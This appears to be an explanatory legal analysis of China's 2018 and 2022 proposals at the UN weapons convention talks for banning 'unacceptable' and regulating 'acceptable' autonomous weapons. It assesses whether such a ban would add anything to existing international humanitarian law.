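# China's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons, and whether banning the unacceptable ones would be new law

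## What does the law of war already forbid, and what could a ban change?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, a soldier might launch a small drone with an explosive charge towards farmland, where it circles for an hour, compares its camera images with stored pictures of tanks, and dives on the first match. The soldier chose the area, the time and the kind of target, but software determined which vehicle to hit and the exact moment of the attack.

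Since 2013, governments have been discussing at the United Nations in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need new international law. China proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The law of war, usually called international humanitarian law (IHL), already limits whom and what armed forces may attack, and with which weapons. It makes some weapons illegal to use even if no treaty names them. The value of a new prohibition therefore depends on how much the existing rules cover.

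### The treaty and the talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The CCW is a framework treaty, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, explains means that its main text holds general provisions, such as the rules for joining and adding to the treaty, while separate protocols contain the prohibitions. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. None deals with autonomous weapons as such, but any party may propose a new protocol on a kind of conventional weapon that the existing ones do not cover.

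States join each protocol separately, so a government can allow a new one to be adopted and then not join it. By July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, but the laser protocol had 109 and the protocol on explosive remnants only 97. The laser protocol is the closest thing to a precedent for autonomous weapons, because the parties adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a laser in war.

In 2016 the CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group has been the main forum for discussing these weapons since its first session in 2017. Every CCW party is a member, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. China, Russia and the United States all took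 part in the 2018 session.

The GGE's mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), requires it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, which means that no party objects. The group cannot resort to a vote, so even one government can hold up the rest. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the effects in 2021 and 2022. In 2021 Russia, with India and Cuba in particular, opposed most of the draft report, and the chair had to issue it as a personal summary. In March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Russian objections took up two days of a five-day session before the chair turned it into an informal meeting. The report the group adopted that July had lost nearly all its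 substance, but it kept a recommendation to "intensify" consideration of the proposals in 2023.

The campaign group Reaching Critical Will complained in its *CCW Report* that states could not even confirm their rules of procedure at the parties' 2023 meeting. The group is partisan, but the official reports are consistent with its general complaint. Consensus is still useful, because when a sentence is adopted, no party has blocked it, including Russia and the United States.

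In 2018 the group affirmed, as one of ten guiding principles, that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including any future lethal autonomous ones. It added an eleventh principle the next year. The group did not agree on what a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is. Some delegations thought a working definition essential, while others did not want the lack of one to delay the talks. Boulanin prefers to leave out "lethal" because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and with what effect, not on its design. An autonomous weapon can also wreck a radar station without killing anyone.

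### The rules on attack

The fullest statement of the existing rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. (It is separate from the CCW's own Protocol I, on undetectable fragments.) The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, published the text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Three rules in Additional Protocol I govern any attack, so any attack with the tank-hunting drone must comply with all three.

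The first rule is distinction, which Article 48 sets out. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An abandoned tank with children playing on it may exactly match a weapon's stored image of a target and still fail that test. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes that they are. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and places of worship.

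Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no formula for this. Because the rule compares expected harm with anticipated gain, somebody has to make the comparison before the attack, with the information then available. This is harder for the drone than recognising a tank. The drone would find the same match for a tank alone in a field and a tank beside a full bus, but attacking the one beside the bus may be unlawful.

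The precautions in Article 57 are duties of conduct for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. The attacking side must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

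That last duty is hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can call back. A gunner cannot call back an artillery shell either, and armies do not regard shells as illegal for that reason. But a shell lands within a minute or two of the gunner's decision, and much less can change in that time than in the hour the drone spends circling. The article sets no maximum time between the decision and the strike, and it does not explicitly require a human to watch the weapon throughout.

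### Bad weapons and bad attacks

The rules discussed so far apply to particular attacks. IHL also prohibits the use of certain weapons because of their nature, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons depends on the distinction between these two kinds of illegality.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines them in three ways:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
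- attacks with a method or means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective";
- attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

A soldier who sprays a market with rifle fire commits the first kind of indiscriminate attack on the list. The rifle remains a lawful weapon, because the soldier could have aimed it. The other two kinds depend on the weapon itself. If no one can aim a weapon, or no one can contain its effects, it is inherently indiscriminate, and attacking with it is unlawful however careful the user is. Rule 71 in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, which *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* reproduces, prohibits the use of weapons "which are by nature indiscriminate". A companion rule, also in Article 35 of the Protocol, protects soldiers as well as civilians by prohibiting weapons of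 a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

The usual example of a weapon with uncontainable effects is a biological weapon. An army can in a sense aim it, by releasing a germ over an enemy barracks, but the infection then spreads beyond the army's control to soldiers and civilians alike. A US Air Force pamphlet gives this example, and the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* cites it to explain the rule on such effects. The ICRC acknowledges that prohibiting effects an attacker cannot limit "as required" leaves open what limits are required. Its rough answer, drawn from state practice, is that the rule covers weapons whose effects are uncontrollable in time and space and are likely to strike civilians and military targets without distinction.

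If the drone's software reliably tells tanks from tractors in open desert but often makes mistakes in towns, it is hard to call the drone indiscriminate by nature, because a commander can direct it at a military objective in the desert. Sending it into a town would be an unlawful attack with a weapon that is lawful elsewhere. To be indiscriminate by nature, a weapon would have to be unable to separate military targets from civilian ones in any setting where an army would plausibly use it, or behave after launch in ways nobody can confine. Autonomy alone is not enough, and neither is a poor record in one kind of terrain.

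### Whom these rules bind

Additional Protocol I had 174 parties at the start of 2023, according to SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023). It still had 174 in June 2024, when the ICRC (2024) noted with regret that no further state had joined during its reporting period. China and Russia are parties, both with reservations or declarations. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

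Much of the Protocol restates customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The ICRC concludes that the three-part definition of indiscriminate attacks is customary in both wars between states and civil wars. It cites American military manuals and official statements as part of its evidence, and found no official practice to the contrary. The International Court of Justice, in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, called the prohibition of weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets an "intransgressible" principle of customary law.

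France cast the only vote against Article 51 at the conference that drew up the Protocol, objecting that the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper defence against an invader. Seventy-seven states voted in favour and 16 abstained. When France later ratified the Protocol, it entered no reservation to the definition. The three powers that matter most to this subject are therefore already under substantially the same prohibition on using inherently indiscriminate weapons.

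### Using a weapon and building one

Nearly all of these rules apply to the use of weapons. Article 35 makes it unlawful "to employ" certain weapons, and Article 51(4) deals with attacks. A state that designs, builds and stockpiles an inherently indiscriminate weapon, but does not use it, has not breached either article.

Article 36 applies before a weapon is used. A party to the Protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. For the drone, a competent reviewer might conclude that troops may use it in the desert but not in towns.

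This is the one general duty in the Protocol that applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but it is easy to overrate. The article obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be lawful, which is less than the duty to ensure compliance that the ICRC (2017) describes. It does not expressly require the state to stop developing a weapon whose use it finds unlawful, though other rules would forbid that use. Each government conducts its own review, and the article does not require it to publish the result or let anyone else check it. Two states could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon without having to explain why.

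Article 36 does not bind the United States as a treaty rule. The GGE's 2018 principles include a nearly identical requirement, which the American delegation did not block. But that requirement begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so it does not change any state's duties.

Treaties on particular weapons can ban more than use, and they vary in what else they ban. The CCW's protocol on undetectable fragments bans only use, while its protocol on blinding lasers also bans transferring them to any state or other group. According to UNODA's summary, neither protocol prohibits development or production.

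The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had the same omission. It prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their development, production or storage. AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol* gives this as the reason that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. SIPRI records that some states joined the 1925 Protocol with reservations that kept their right to use these weapons against non-parties or against an enemy that used them first. These reservations widened the gap, and a state that intended to retaliate with gas needed a stock of it. Many states withdrew their reservations after the later conventions, with which the reservations were incompatible.

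The distinction is a live one for autonomous weapons, because the ban that China called for in 2018 covered use and left development alone.

### Two tiers

Most current proposals follow what diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would prohibit certain autonomous weapons outright and place specific limits and requirements on the development and use of all others. Boulanin found an emerging consensus in 2022 that this was a useful way to organise the discussion, and counted China's paper of that year among the proposals built on it. The approach does not settle which weapons belong in the prohibited tier, whether the prohibition would extend to development and production, or whether the result should be a treaty.

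It also leaves unclear what a new ban would add to existing law. Boulanin notes that the proposals before the GGE in 2022 all used IHL as the baseline for judging which autonomous weapons are acceptable. On that baseline, a weapon that armed forces cannot use in compliance with IHL is already "de facto prohibited".

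## What did China propose in 2018, and what did it change in 2022?

In December 2016, before the GGE had met, China told the other CCW parties that existing law was not enough for autonomous weapons. In the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China accepted that IHL governs the use of LAWS in principle, but saw "considerable uncertainties" in applying it. It doubted that such a weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians, said it could not make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for its use. China thought national weapons reviews would help, but noted that they vary between states and are not binding. To "fill the legal gap", it supported a binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS, with the protocol on blinding lasers as a model.

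China's proposal already concerned the use of LAWS, sixteen months before its better-known call of 2018. The protocol's scope was unclear because China had not yet explained what it meant by LAWS. The delegation called a definition the "precondition" for any other discussion. It wanted states to define the human role strictly, and it dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners favour, as too vague. It warned that LAWS would make wars cheaper and easier to start, but also thought them well suited to missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat. In the meantime, it asked states only to use them cautiously.

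### Five characteristics

China defined LAWS by five characteristics in a position paper for the GGE's April 2018 session (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7, dated 11 April). Kania (2018) quotes the definitions of the last four in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, reproduces an academic summary that includes the first.

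- **Lethality:** the weapon has enough payload, or charge, to be lethal.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes in or controls the weapon's operation "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
- **Indiscriminate effect:** the device will "execute the task of killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
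- **Evolution:** the device can learn by itself from its surroundings, so that what it is able to do grows "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The definition of autonomy is less exact than it looks, because it depends on when a "task" begins. The soldier with the tank-hunting drone planned the attack, launched the drone and then did nothing more. A human therefore intervenes in the task if it includes the planning, but not if it begins at launch.

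The fourth characteristic matters most for the legal question. In 2016 China had doubted whether LAWS could distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and in 2018 it made killing regardless of target part of its definition of LAWS. An autonomous weapon that could reliably make the distinction would have resolved the 2016 doubt, and under the 2018 definition it would not count as a LAWS.

Kania points out that the definition also leaves out highly autonomous weapons that have even limited human involvement, or a failsafe that lets operators shut them down after a malfunction. She also notes that China left its earlier support for a binding protocol out of the paper and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms".

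### The call of 13 April

China addressed that omission two days later. On 13 April, the last day of the session, its delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed the call in a statement to the meeting the same day. It had asked the delegation what the ban would cover, and reported that China "has confirmed that its ban call is limited to use only".

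In June the coalition's coordinator, Wareham (2018), reported more fully in *Report on Activities* that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. Her list of 26 countries in favour of a ban marks China with an asterisk to show this difference. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, record that the announcement made China the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to support a ban. The other four (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) rejected any negotiation of new law at the same session.

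China's delegation spoke of "fully autonomous" weapons, which can cover far more than the class in its position paper. Boulanin and colleagues read the proposed ban as applying to weapons with the five characteristics. That is the natural reading, since China had submitted its definition that same week.

Neither the Campaign's statement nor Wareham's report records why the delegation limited its proposed ban to use. The position paper hints at a reason in a line Kania quotes, which says China wanted no prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology". Much of the software in an autonomous weapon also has civilian uses, so a government with that worry would be wary of a ban on development. The blinding laser protocol, which China had named as its model in 2016, doesn't ban development either.

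Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) more bluntly calls the limit "unsurprising" because China is among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons. Human Rights Watch is not a neutral source, since it helped found the Campaign and wants development banned as well. The report also found that by August 2020 China had not explicitly repeated its call for a new treaty.

### Strategic ambiguity?

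Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force released details of a forthcoming contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for using them in combat. Kania, who studies the Chinese military, thought the coincidence illustrated that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. She called its position "strategic ambiguity", in which China could side with the states that wanted a ban while keeping its options open.

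Kania's best evidence is a comparison of definitions. In a 2011 entry, the Chinese military's own dictionary defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That definition fits the tank-hunting drone almost perfectly. It does not require the weapon to be impossible to stop, or to kill regardless of target. As Kania argues, a ban on weapons with all those extra features could be symbolic, and could implicitly legitimise autonomous weapons without them.

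Kania also considers a more aggressive motive. The Chinese military has a concept of "legal warfare", which means using law to restrict an adversary or make it look illegitimate. China might have hoped to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion about killer robots. Kania offers this only as a possibility, and she has no direct evidence of the delegation's intentions.

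The drone contest is good evidence that China was developing autonomous swarms, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because the delegation had openly left development out of its proposed ban. The shared date also doesn't show that the diplomats and the air force had coordinated, and Kania herself allows for "daylight" between the two.

She also doubted that the Chinese military would use fully autonomous weapons, because the technology was still brittle and command is so centralised that officers hesitate to give even their human subordinates much freedom. A military this preoccupied with control has its own reasons to avoid a weapon that it cannot stop and that learns things nobody expected, so China seems to give up little by promising not to use one, as it proposed in 2018.

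In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) agree that China supports a legal ban on LAWS while promoting a narrow understanding of them. They attribute this ambivalence to competing practices in China's economy, science, defence and diplomacy. If they are right, the ambiguity may not be a deliberate strategy.

Chinese delegates rejected the charge that the definition is too narrow when it was put to them. *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces a passage in which they answer that rapid technical progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a fair defence of the second characteristic, but it does not explain why a weapon with no human oversight must also be unstoppable and indiscriminate to meet the definition.

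### The 2022 paper

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6), dated 9 August 2022, narrows its subject over several paragraphs before distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons.

China wanted the talks to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". It argued that the technology has both civilian and military uses, so a broader discussion would produce more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. It added that the CCW was never intended to prohibit all conventional weapons. China's focus on lethal payloads is the opposite of Boulanin's advice to leave "lethal" out of the definition.

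China also saw no humanitarian concern in autonomy outside the "killing chain", the sequence of steps by which a weapon system attacks a target. Its example was a drone that collects intelligence, however autonomous the drone may be. Two paragraphs later, though, it listed the links of the chain as "observation, orientation, decision, action and other critical links", and reconnaissance is observation. If a drone finds a vehicle, identifies it as a tank by itself and sends the coordinates to a gunner, the first paragraph seems to place its autonomy outside the killing chain, but the later one places it at the first link.

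China argued that even within the chain, autonomy at certain links does not necessarily cause indiscriminate effects. It therefore warned that "general prohibitions or restrictions" could undermine countries' legitimate defence, and even their right to use the technology peacefully. The warning applies to blanket regulation as well as a blanket ban.

China asked the GGE to distinguish remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons from one another, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. It attached no rules to these distinctions. Neither of its two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, depends on whether a weapon attacks people or equipment.

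In paragraphs 10 to 13, China proposed that states consider prohibiting unacceptable autonomous weapons systems, which it identified by the five characteristics, and regulating acceptable ones. An acceptable system may have "a high degree of autonomy" but is "always under human control". China said that people can use such a system in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and can suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the basic principles of IHL, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

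That explanation still falls short of the strict definition of the human role that China had demanded in 2016. The requirement that humans can suspend the system is fairly concrete, but China did not specify whether somebody has to watch the weapon throughout its mission, or how quickly the weapon must respond to an order to stop.

For the acceptable class, China supported "tiered and categorized regulation" and measures to reduce risk. Governments should "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" according to their national situation, and could share information through case studies and workshops. Developers and users would need thorough training, and states could make ethical norms a priority. Under this plan, acceptable weapons might face no common international rules beyond those that already exist, so two governments could follow China's proposal and still put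 very different limits on the same drone.

### What changed

The wording of the five characteristics hardly moved.

| Characteristic | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough payload, or charge, to be lethal | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | The same |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to terminate "the device" | No way to terminate "the operation" |
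| Indiscriminate killing | "Indiscriminate effect"; a "task" of killing and maiming | "Indiscriminate killing"; a "mission" of killing and maiming |
| Evolution | "in a way exceeding human expectations" | "in a degree exceeding human expectations" |

The third row is the only one where the new wording might change the legal meaning. Suppose operators can call a drone back but cannot switch it off or destroy it. They can terminate the operation but arguably not the device, so the drone would have this characteristic under the 2018 wording but not under the 2022 wording. China gave no sign that it intended this change, which may just be loose drafting.

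The important change in 2022 was that China used the five characteristics only to identify the class of weapons that states should prohibit. In 2018 it had used them to define LAWS as a whole, so a weapon without them was not covered at all. A highly autonomous weapon with an off switch was not a LAWS under the 2018 paper, but under the 2022 paper it can be an acceptable autonomous weapons system, which China wants states to regulate.

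China also reopened the definition of LAWS. It said the new classification "will not hamper further discussions" of that definition, and near the start of the paper it described LAWS as potentially "a tool to maintain national security". That would be a strange description of weapons that nobody can stop and that kill regardless of target, so by 2022 China was evidently using the name for a wider group of weapons, including some it thought states could legitimately want.

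The 2022 proposal therefore covers more weapons than the 2018 one, but all the additional weapons fall in the regulated tier. The list that defines the prohibited tier is practically unchanged.

### Does a weapon need all five?

Paragraph 11 of the 2022 paper introduces the five as basic characteristics that should "include but not limited to the following". In paragraph 12, China considers systems "with all of the five characteristics" clearly "anti-human" and suggests a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems".

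The two paragraphs are hard to reconcile. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be prohibited, each addition narrows the ban. Yet the first paragraph leaves the list open, which seems to invite a broader ban. Additions could broaden the ban only if a weapon could qualify with just some of the characteristics, and China nowhere stated that it could.

Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, reads the five features as cumulative in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), so a weapon with only four would escape the ban. This is the better reading of China's proposal, because China described the legal instrument only in paragraph 12, where it covers systems with all five. Under that paragraph, having all five is enough for prohibition, but the text does not rule out prohibiting a weapon with four. China also encouraged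 "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", so it did not regard the list as finished.

Under the cumulative reading, some weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable. A weapon that attacks only tanks but that humans cannot suspend after launch is not unacceptable, because it does not kill regardless of target. It is not acceptable either, because humans must be able to suspend an acceptable system at any time. China did not explain what states should do with such a weapon.

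### Use or development?

When the Campaign asked in 2018, the delegation said the ban would cover only use. The 2022 paper contains no equivalent answer. In it, China wrote of prohibiting unacceptable "weapons systems", without the words "the use of", and a ban on a weapon system could cover making it as well as firing it. But China again offered the blinding laser protocol as the example to follow, and that protocol does not prohibit development. The text supports either reading, so it does not show that China had given up its earlier limit.

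China wrote in paragraph 15 that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities" and ensure the necessary interaction between humans and machines throughout the life cycle of "such weapons systems". This went further than its 2018 call, but self-restraint is voluntary, and the paragraph comes directly after the one on regulating acceptable systems. China seems to have been asking for restraint in work on weapons it did not propose to ban.

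## Which weapons would be unacceptable, and would banning them add anything?

At the GGE's July 2022 session, Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality in China's 2022 proposal because it thought this could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. (Delegations already had the proposal, though it is dated 9 August.) China replied that states must take the five characteristics together and cannot single any of them out, according to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*. A weapon therefore needs all five to fall under China's ban.

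### Four weapons

The tank-hunting drone is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Suppose an army buys two versions, one with a radio link that lets an operator watch the flight and call the drone back, and one that nobody can reach after launch. The table compares both with an anti-personnel mine that has no self-destruct mechanism, and with an imaginary swarm of armed drones that learns as it fights, cannot be stopped, and attacks anything it meets.

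| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossible to terminate | Indiscriminate killing | Evolution | China's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a recall link | Yes | No, if an operator supervises | No | No | No | Acceptable, if it complies with IHL |
| Same drone, no link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Mostly | Yes | No | Neither |
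| Learning swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unacceptable |

The drone with a link lacks autonomy in China's sense because an operator who can call off the attack still has some control. Other definitions are wider. The SIPRI report *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) counts a weapon as autonomous if it normally selects and attacks targets without human input, even when an operator supervises and can override it.

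The mine is one of the least discriminating weapons in use, since it explodes under soldiers and children alike. Engineers can dig it up, but nobody can switch it off from a distance. The ban would still not cover it, because it doesn't learn. China might not even count a mine as autonomous, since the Chinese delegation asked the GGE to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones.

The drone without a link fits neither of China's two classes. China seems to have meant the classes to cover everything, because it proposed sorting autonomous weapons "into two categories". But it defined each class separately, and some weapons meet neither definition. Bruun's report avoids this gap by prohibiting weapons and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances and putting every other autonomous weapon in the regulated tier.

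Mako, in the Lieber Institute article, reads China as allowing any weapon that lacks at least one of the five characteristics, provided there is "appropriate" human involvement. This reading closes the gap, but states would have to choose how to treat the drone without a link. They could regulate it as an acceptable weapon and drop the requirement that humans can suspend such weapons at any time, or they could keep the requirement, in which case the rules for acceptable weapons would forbid the drone.

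The same difficulty can arise with the drone that has a radio link. If an enemy jams the link mid-flight, the operator can no longer call the drone back. China did not explain whether a weapon remains acceptable when its operator loses contact.

### The redundancy argument

The case that China's ban would be redundant has four steps:

1. A system must kill indiscriminately to be unacceptable.
2. IHL already forbids armed forces to use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.
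3. IHL therefore already forbids them to use any unacceptable system.
4. A ban on use alone would forbid nothing new.

Canada raised a similar objection at the July 2022 session to a paper by seven European states, which suggested that states "should" not develop or use weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Acheson reports that Canada said the word ought to be "must", because this was already an obligation. By including development in that obligation, Canada went further than the express terms of Article 36, which require only a review.

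The argument works only if China's fourth characteristic, killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", means the same as being indiscriminate by nature, and the two don't match exactly. An artillery shell also kills whoever is under it, but it is lawful because a gunner can aim it. Suppose a commander releases the learning swarm at an enemy fleet in mid-ocean, with twenty minutes of battery and no other ship within hundreds of kilometres. The swarm would attack anything it met, but it could reach only warships, so the commander has arguably directed it at a military objective by choosing where to release it.

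The other characteristics remove most of this difference. If nobody can stop the swarm and its abilities grow unexpectedly, a commander can rarely be confident of confining its effects as IHL requires. The swarm would also attack sailors who had surrendered or been shipwrecked, whom IHL protects. Only a few artificial cases remain in which China's ban might forbid a use that IHL allows.

The phrase could also be read more loosely, to mean only that the device carries on with its mission whatever changes around it. That reading is strained, because a weapon that attacks only tanks does not kill regardless of target, and China called the characteristic "indiscriminate killing". If the looser reading were right, though, the ban would add something to existing law. The drone without a link would fit it, since the drone would still attack its target tank if a bus stopped alongside. A version that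 also learned beyond expectations could then have all five characteristics and be banned, although a commander might lawfully use it in empty desert.

China says the list is "not limited to" the five characteristics, but a longer list would not make the ban add more to existing law either. China's answer to Canada suggests that a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be unacceptable, so a sixth would only shrink a class of weapons almost all of which IHL already forbids.

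### The blinding laser model

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), China's chosen model, is short. It prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It covers harm to the naked eye or to an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone, and they must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers.

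The protocol does not cover blindness that is a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. It also has no provisions for verifying compliance, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), the ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck explains that the protocol does not ban production because four states objected, although ten wanted a ban. The four argued that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

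The protocol probably went beyond settled law. Experts the ICRC consulted in 1991 disagreed about whether blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal. The most relevant rule was the one against unnecessary suffering, but opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The rule against indiscriminate weapons did not make such lasers illegal, because a soldier can aim a laser precisely. The protocol therefore resolved a legal dispute, and its ban on transfer added a duty missing from the rules on use.

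The precedent is less helpful to China than it first appears, because experts disagreed about whether it was lawful to blind soldiers with a laser, while hardly anyone could defend using a swarm that kills regardless of target.

The laser ban also affected products. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese company, marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The United States was about to manufacture a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. In January its delegation had called a protocol inadvisable, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. After pressure from members of Congress and Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon reversed its policy in September. It cancelled the rifle laser while the conference was meeting, and there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its product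 too.

Bruun argues on the ICRC's law and policy blog that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest, such as blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck's history suggests that this is too strong, because there was some interest in blinding lasers in early 1995 and political pressure helped to end it. China's ban could have a comparable effect only if somebody wanted to build a weapon with all five characteristics.

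### What a ban could still add

Even if using a weapon is already illegal, a ban on making or selling it can be new. Austria argued for the laser protocol's ban on transfers because, without it, a party might supply the weapon to a non-party that would use it. China's 2022 paper does not mention transfer, but a treaty modeled on the laser protocol would ban it, though not development or production.

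A ban could also make the law more certain. How to apply IHL to autonomous weapons is still partly unclear or disputed, according to SIPRI's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. If a treaty bans a specific weapon, governments no longer have to judge its legality in separate reviews.

That works only if they can tell which weapons the treaty covers. The negotiators of the laser ban disagreed over the word "specifically". The United States thought that "specifically designed" to blind included lasers with other functions, while France understood the word to mean "exclusively". The ICRC persuaded them to spell out the American meaning. China's criteria are much vaguer. It is unclear whose expectations a weapon's learning must exceed, or by how much. A reviewer would also need much the same evidence as in an existing legal review to decide whether a weapon kills regardless of target.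 The wording mainly clarifies the extreme cases, which were already in little doubt.

Stigma is harder to measure. Doswald-Beck thought the laser protocol had stigmatised deliberate blinding, and was encouraged that governments seemed to be following its general purpose instead of exploiting its exemption for optical equipment. China's description of unacceptable systems as "anti-human" might stigmatise them in a similar way, at least to some extent. But Kania warned that a narrow ban could make the weapons just outside it look legitimate. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

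For states outside the 1977 Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, a new treaty could put the prohibition in writing and add a ban on transfer. It would change little about use, which customary law already covers, and governments that never joined the Protocol could also decline to join the new treaty.

A ban based on China's wording would therefore prohibit transfer, if states copied the laser protocol closely, and might add some stigma. The wording does not clearly cover development, although a ban on development would add the most to existing law.

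### Is existing law enough?

Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegation said that international humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that they could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of control.

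Russia has a strong case on China's unacceptable class, at least for use. Its case is weaker for the drone without a link, because IHL does not specify how long such a weapon may hunt without supervision. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether an hour is too long.

The United States also opposes new binding instruments because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a March Reuters report, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). It has been more willing than Russia to elaborate on that law. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) summarises a 2022 paper in which the United States and five allies set out the relevant IHL alongside non-binding good practices. The United States told the same GGE that non-binding documents had helped develop IHL before. In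 September 2026 the American delegation wanted further work on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and on when states should review weapons they have modified.

Anyone who takes this position concedes that the law needs clarifying, but the position doesn't settle whether the clarification should be legally binding. A state that doubts its rivals' good faith has reason to want a treaty.

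The ICRC told the September meeting that negotiators should take up two prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The prohibition on targeting people would clearly be new, because a drone that attacked only enemy soldiers and reliably spared civilians and anyone surrendering could be lawful today. China could accept such a drone if its operator could suspend the attack, but the ICRC would ban it.

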